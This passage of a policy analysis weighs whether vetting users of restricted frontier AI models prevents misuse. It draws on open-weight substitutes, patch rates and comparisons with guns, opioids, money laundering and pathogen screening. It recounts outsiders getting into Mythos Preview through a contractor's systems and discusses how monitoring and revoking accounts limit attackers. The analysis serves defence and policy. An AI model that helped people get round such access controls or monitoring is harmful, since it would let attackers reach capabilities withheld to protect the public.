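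None of these figures measures how many blocked attackers switch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help them. This is evidence of interest in GLM-5.2, but some of those hackers may never have tried to use a closed model, in which case vetting did not divert them to it.

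### Whether defenders used their head start

Defenders with early access had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Mozilla used this time unusually well. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers credit both the model and their own better methods for directing AI models and filtering out false leads. An organisation without engineers who can do this would get less from the same access.

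Even so, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, broke into Firefox six times in the autumn despite hundreds of repairs, partly because attackers could learn where to look from each new repair. The repairs may still have made attacks harder. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw as well as the one Mozilla had just fixed, and Mozilla fixed that second flaw on October 27. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the fastest attack took only 12 hours.

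Other developers seem to have fixed far less of what AI has found. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had jumped after Mythos, but disclosed flaws haven't necessarily been fixed. In November the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. On those numbers, about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed.

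The true share is probably higher. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that by late April Mozilla alone had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That is more than the ledger's total for all software seven months later, so the ledger must leave out many repairs Glasswing partners made to their own products. For the same reason, we can't divide the 217 fixes by the more than 10,000 flaws the partners found. But unless the ledger is badly out of date, maintainers still have thousands of known flaws to repair.

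An invented example shows how much those repairs matter. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders find 500 and fix 100, and attackers with an open-weight model would later find 200 of the original 1,000:

| | Attackers find flaws at random | Attackers find only flaws that defenders had found |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 100 | 20 of the 200 are useless to attackers | 40 are useless |
| Defenders fix all 500 | 100 are useless | All 200 are useless |

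The second column may be closer to the truth, because similar models probably notice similar flaws. If so, a head start could be very valuable to an organisation that repairs every flaw it finds, but one that repairs only a fifth of them would still leave attackers with 160 of their 200.

An open-weight developer can also give defenders a head start, but so far it has been much shorter. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration rules at Anthropic and OpenAI. At its April pace, Mozilla could have made about 200 repairs in two weeks, but few organisations can work that fast. Governments could press for longer delays. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but it reportedly doesn't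 cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

### Getting in through someone else

A refused user may not need a substitute if they can get the restricted model itself. A few people from a private online chat group got access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Someone who worked for a contractor appears to have helped them. When Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, the group was still using the model and had demonstrated it to the reporters.

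The group apparently acted out of curiosity and had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random chat group could get in, China must have got in already. That is a guess, but it would be unwise to assume that an intelligence service would have more trouble than a group of hobbyists.

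Nobody in the group had to pass a check, so stricter checks on Anthropic's partners would not have kept them out. More worryingly, the outsiders kept their access for two weeks, even though Anthropic could monitor use and revoke access. Anthropic could still cut them off, which Z.ai cannot do to someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3.

Lindner also thought that a leak was almost inevitable, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person with access has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, whether by selling a login, lending one or falling for a trick:

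| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 (the limit for Specialized Access) | 2% |
| 75 (the limit for Red Team Access) | 7% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 7,500 (100 organisations with 75 users each) | Over 99.9% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and careful organisations may do much better. But the table shows that Anthropic's user limits can keep the risk low at each organisation without keeping it low across a large program. The companies should expect some leaks as they admit more defenders, and the harm will depend on how quickly they notice.

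Unlike a patient who sells prescribed tablets and has fewer left, an approved AI user can lend out an account and keep using it. One login could serve several people, and outsiders who borrow it get the full capability, so r is 1 for them. But heavy use from an unfamiliar place may expose a shared account, while nobody can trace where a tablet went.

Approved users could also misuse the model themselves, or pass on an exploit without sharing the account. Without published figures on removals, outsiders can't estimate how often either happens, how many applicants got in with false documents, or how many approved users have resold their accounts.

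### What is known about biology

AISI says its cybersecurity results can't be extended to other abilities. In biology, a refused user might turn to a general open-weight model or a specialised design tool, and the evidence on both is incomplete.

General open-weight models know a good deal of science. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model came close to Mythos Preview on two science tests but was far behind at building exploits:

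| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Olympiad-style science problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Building exploits | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The gap on the first test may be small partly because the test has become easy, and two models that both get nearly everything right can't differ much. Physics and chemistry questions are also a poor way to judge whether a model could help with a dangerous pathogen.

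CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. A refused user can therefore get an answer more easily from GLM-5.2, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so they might be useless or wrong.

A refused user can also turn to specialised biology tools, many of which are already free. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review based partly on expert interviews, lists several open-source programs for predicting or designing protein structures, including RFdiffusion3, which is about ten times faster than its predecessor. Such tools still outperform large general-purpose biology models on specific tasks, so restricting a chatbot leaves some of the best software available to everyone. But evaluations show that biological models perform poorly on cases unlike their training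 data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

The lag could grow here because companies are training their best tools on private data, and some don't let outsiders use their latest models at all. If progress depends on data that only a few companies have, open-source developers may find it harder to catch up than they have in cybersecurity, where anyone can practise on public software. The experts NTI interviewed expected the divide between open and proprietary tools to widen, but NTI doesn't estimate the present lag in months.

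It is also unclear how much more harm an amateur could do with the best AI model. NTI describes the early studies as mixed. In a randomised trial, AI models did not significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work as of mid-2025. In another study, the group with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. A third found that AI helped substantially with biology done entirely on a computer. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so these results may understate what a novice could do now.

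OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their April 2026 models could meaningfully help people with some technical background but could not replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon. If open-weight models trailed by four months in biology, as they do in general, they would have reached that level around August. No test described here shows whether they did.

Anyone who wants to turn a design into a real organism needs materials and a laboratory, whichever model they used. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require American companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen each order and verify the customer's identity. Both steps are now voluntary. Someone who switched from a vetted model to an open-weight one would still face these checks when ordering DNA from those companies.

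## How far the evidence applies to AI

No study has followed attackers after an AI company refused them access, so any forecast of what vetting will achieve has to rely on evidence from other fields. Some of the differences between AI and drugs, guns or explosives favour vetting, while others count against it.

### What is different about AI

An opioid user who loses a prescription may soon be in withdrawal, and so looks for a substitute at once. Someone who is refused an exploit has no comparable physical need. A person with a grudge and little skill may give up when a model refuses, or settle for something less harmful. This favours vetting because it lowers s, the share of blocked users who switch, though it applies less to ransomware gangs, who make their living from attacks. But a hacker who is in no hurry can wait six months for a better open-weight model, so vetting will only delay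 some of the attacks it seems to prevent.

Vetting may work less well for AI than for drugs because AI models and their output can be copied. A dealer who sells a tablet has one fewer left, and the price of methamphetamine tripled when US authorities cut off supplies of its ingredients in 1995. People refused access to a restricted AI model can turn to one whose weights have been published, and their doing so doesn't make that model scarcer, except perhaps by increasing demand for chips. Closing the company that published the weights wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. A restricted model stays on the company's servers, but an approved user can still share an exploit the model wrote, and any number of people can use it until someone fixes the flaw.

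An AI company can monitor each use and close an account immediately, whereas a gun dealer may never see a gun again after selling it. Vetting might therefore work better for AI than for guns, particularly in cybersecurity. Breaking into a company's network can take many requests over several days, so closing the intruder's account partway through can leave the attack unfinished. In biology, a user might need only a few answers before starting months of laboratory work, and the company can't take those answers back. Google DeepMind suggests in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers could restrict users who often trigger safety monitors, but this would do little to stop someone who asks a few careful questions.

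Heroin was deadlier than the tablets it replaced, while open-weight models are still weaker than the best closed ones. That difference also favours vetting, but less than the gap in ability suggests, because nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs privately. Suppose ten attackers would each do 10 units of harm with a closed model, and monitoring stops five of them before they do any, leaving a total of 50. If all ten use an open-weight model that is 60% as useful, they do 60. So r, the relative harm of a switcher, is 1.2 rather than the 0.6 that ability alone would give, and refusing these attackers increases the harm if more than five in six of them switch. This calculation applies mainly to attackers careless enough to use a monitored model.

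Finally, one admitted attacker can harm many people. Much of the harm from opioid misuse falls on the person taking the drug, so a check that stops 90% of misusers might prevent something like 90% of the harm in its own channel. That reasoning fails if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. Here is the chance that at least one gets past the same check, assuming it catches each of them independently:

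| Malicious applicants | Expected number who pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 50 | 5 | Over 99% |

If ten malicious people apply, the check needs about a 99.5% chance of catching each one to keep the chance that any get through below 5%. This is a reason not to rely on vetting alone, and a much stronger one in biology than in cybersecurity, where most attacks do limited damage and a company can still prevent a lot of harm by stopping nine attackers out of ten.

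### Cybersecurity and guns

Gun checks are probably the nearest match for cybersecurity. In both cases, people who misuse the tools usually want to hurt or rob someone else, attacks are common enough for researchers to count, and people who fail the check can often get something similar elsewhere. Approved users can also supply their friends. If the match is good, vetting should modestly reduce attacks by the people it refuses, as California's handgun denials did, but should not visibly change national cybercrime figures. Demanding more of applicants, as Connecticut's licensing law does, may achieve more than a quick records check.

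In one respect, the gun evidence overstates how well vetting would work for AI. The jail inmates interviewed in Chicago relied on people they trusted to get them guns, but a hacker can download a model without knowing anyone.

AI can reasonably be compared to opioids instead. A hacker who is refused access switches to a different product, as a patient who turns to heroin does, and the quality of that product can change within months. The switch also hides the hacker from whoever was keeping records. Saxe's warning about GLM-5.2 closely resembles the warning that prescription monitoring would drive patients to heroin.

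Opioid restrictions backfired because the substitute was more likely to kill the people who switched to it. A hacker who switches to an open-weight model faces no such danger. The opioid studies are therefore useful for thinking about who switches to a substitute and when, but the gun studies are a better guide to how much harm results.

### What bank checks have achieved

The evidence on outcomes is discouraging for banks' customer checks, which supporters of vetting often cite as a precedent. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*.

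The best-known estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is even less favorable: the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), which gives the figures behind this estimate, authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

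Pol warned that the data were poorly validated and the findings could not be definitive. The $3 trillion figure is especially doubtful. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, globally or nationally. Ferwerda describes one criticised model that relied on a survey of fraud experts, only 10% of whom replied. Europol estimates that about 2% of criminal proceeds are confiscated, according to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025). That is at least 20 times Pol's figure, but it still means criminals keep about 98% of their proceeds.

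A more serious objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. Like the number of gun sales denied, they don't show how the checks changed what criminals did. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) describes traffickers who moved cash from the Netherlands to Colombia in couriers' suitcases. This cost them 10–15% of the money, compared with perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer. If bank checks forced them to use couriers, the checks made drug trafficking more expensive even when no money was seized.

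The costs come from only six operations that Dutch police broke up between 2003 and 2011, and the researchers who analysed them were unsure why the traffickers had chosen such an expensive method. Even if bank checks do make laundering more expensive, they might not reduce crime much. Reuter and Truman, whom Public Accountant quotes, calculated that high-level dealers, who need laundering, account for at most 25% of the retail price of cocaine and heroin. Doubling the cost of laundering from 5% to 10% would therefore raise the retail price by only about 1.25%. An effect that small would be very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence that bank checks reduce crime doesn't prove that they do nothing.

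The checks do seem to help investigators. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), on the Global Anticorruption Blog, summarises US findings from Nazzari and Reuter's review that banks' reports of suspicious transactions often support investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers. The Transnational Institute says terrorists need so little money that financial controls are unlikely to cut them off, but that the controls may produce useful intelligence. An AI company's records could likewise help the police even if its checks excluded few attackers.

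Banks also have a motive to ignore money laundering, since launderers can be profitable customers. Almost every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for breaking the rules. An AI company probably earns too little from any one attacker to have the same motive, though it earns more by approving customers than by refusing them.

Regulators can also mistake compliance for results. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, found that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). An AI company could make the same mistake by treating the number of identity documents it had checked as evidence that it had reduced misuse.

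Controls on money laundering have also harmed honest customers. Levi (2020) writes in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* that banks have closed the accounts of individuals, businesses and charities, and that these closures have seldom been explicitly linked to a reduction in crime. Some banks cut ties with whole countries because that is easier than judging each customer. AI companies may also be tempted to refuse whole countries where documents are hard to verify.

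### Biology and explosives

Of the three systems, explosives licensing is the most like vetting people who want to use AI for biology. Both involve a great many harmless users and perhaps a handful of people planning mass murder. Attackers in both cases also need physical materials, so suppliers have another chance to notice something odd. The comparison suggests that counting attacks won't show for decades whether vetting works in biology. Companies would have to test the check itself, for instance by hiring people to apply under false pretences.

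There is also a case for comparing AI with guns. A typical bomber has no professional reason to buy precursors and has to invent one, as Breivik did with his farm. But the person most capable of making a biological weapon may be a trained scientist with a clean record and an excellent reason to request access. A records check will pass that person just as a gun check passes a first-time offender. Explosives are still the better guide to how rare and severe an attack would be, but they are little help in understanding qualified insiders, for whom the rules on handling dangerous pathogens are more useful.

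### Screening people who handle pathogens

In the United States, people must pass an FBI security check to work with anthrax, Ebola and the other pathogens and toxins on a government list. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites such controls as a model for AI.

The FBI takes applicants' fingerprints and searches criminal, immigration, mental-health, military and counterterrorism records. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the FBI has little discretion because the law lists who is barred. The list covers much the same people as the gun laws, such as felons and unlawful drug users, but adds anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

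Very few people fail the check. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about one in 235. It refused between 10 and 30 people a year from 2015 to 2023. Of the 18 refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. None was refused as a suspected terrorist or foreign agent. Four appealed, and all four lost.

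The small number of refusals might mean that the check deters dangerous people from applying, that laboratories don't hire them, or that hardly any exist. Since the program began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness in the general public from work in regulated laboratories. That is a good safety record, but deliberate attacks are so rare that two decades without one don't prove much.

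The program also combines the personal check with inspections and advance approvals. It conducted 196 inspections in 2024, when about 230 institutions were registered, and institutions need its approval before they transfer a listed pathogen or run certain risky experiments. An AI company that copied only the personal check would leave out these controls, which cost more to run.

The FBI check is probably the closest American equivalent to the biosafety certificate that Wybitul would require for the riskiest biological answers. Only 8,902 people held an approval at the end of 2024, and many vaccine designers and computational biologists never handle a listed pathogen. A company that required this approval would therefore turn away a large share of the scientists it wanted to help.

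### The anthrax letters

Congress created the check after an attack that investigators blamed on an insider. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Arizona Daily Star described the FBI's finding as controversial.

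A panel of experts that later reviewed Ivins' medical records found a long psychiatric history that should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen, but background investigators never contacted her. The Army granted him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the attacks. In his final months at the laboratory, many colleagues noticed him deteriorating but didn't report it.

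The check that Congress introduced might not have stopped him either. It bars people who have been committed to a mental institution or have a formal ruling against them, not everyone who has seen a psychiatrist. A broader rule would exclude many harmless scientists and might discourage others from seeking treatment. Screeners also could not look for a bioterrorist profile, since no member of the panel believed that one exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

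Records of access proved more useful. Investigators didn't trace the spores to a flask that Ivins maintained until 2007, but they could then focus on the few people with access to it. The same evidence cleared Steven Hatfill, another scientist the FBI had investigated, because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. An AI company with complete logs could identify a suspect much faster if the attacker had used its model.

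Ivins would probably have passed any AI vetting program that relied on credentials, because he had the right employer, decades of experience and a legitimate reason to ask about anthrax. Only monitoring after approval would have had much chance of stopping him. OpenAI monitors customers in the upper tier of GPT-Rosalind less strictly than those in the lower tier. The anthrax case is a good reason to monitor the upper tier at least as closely.
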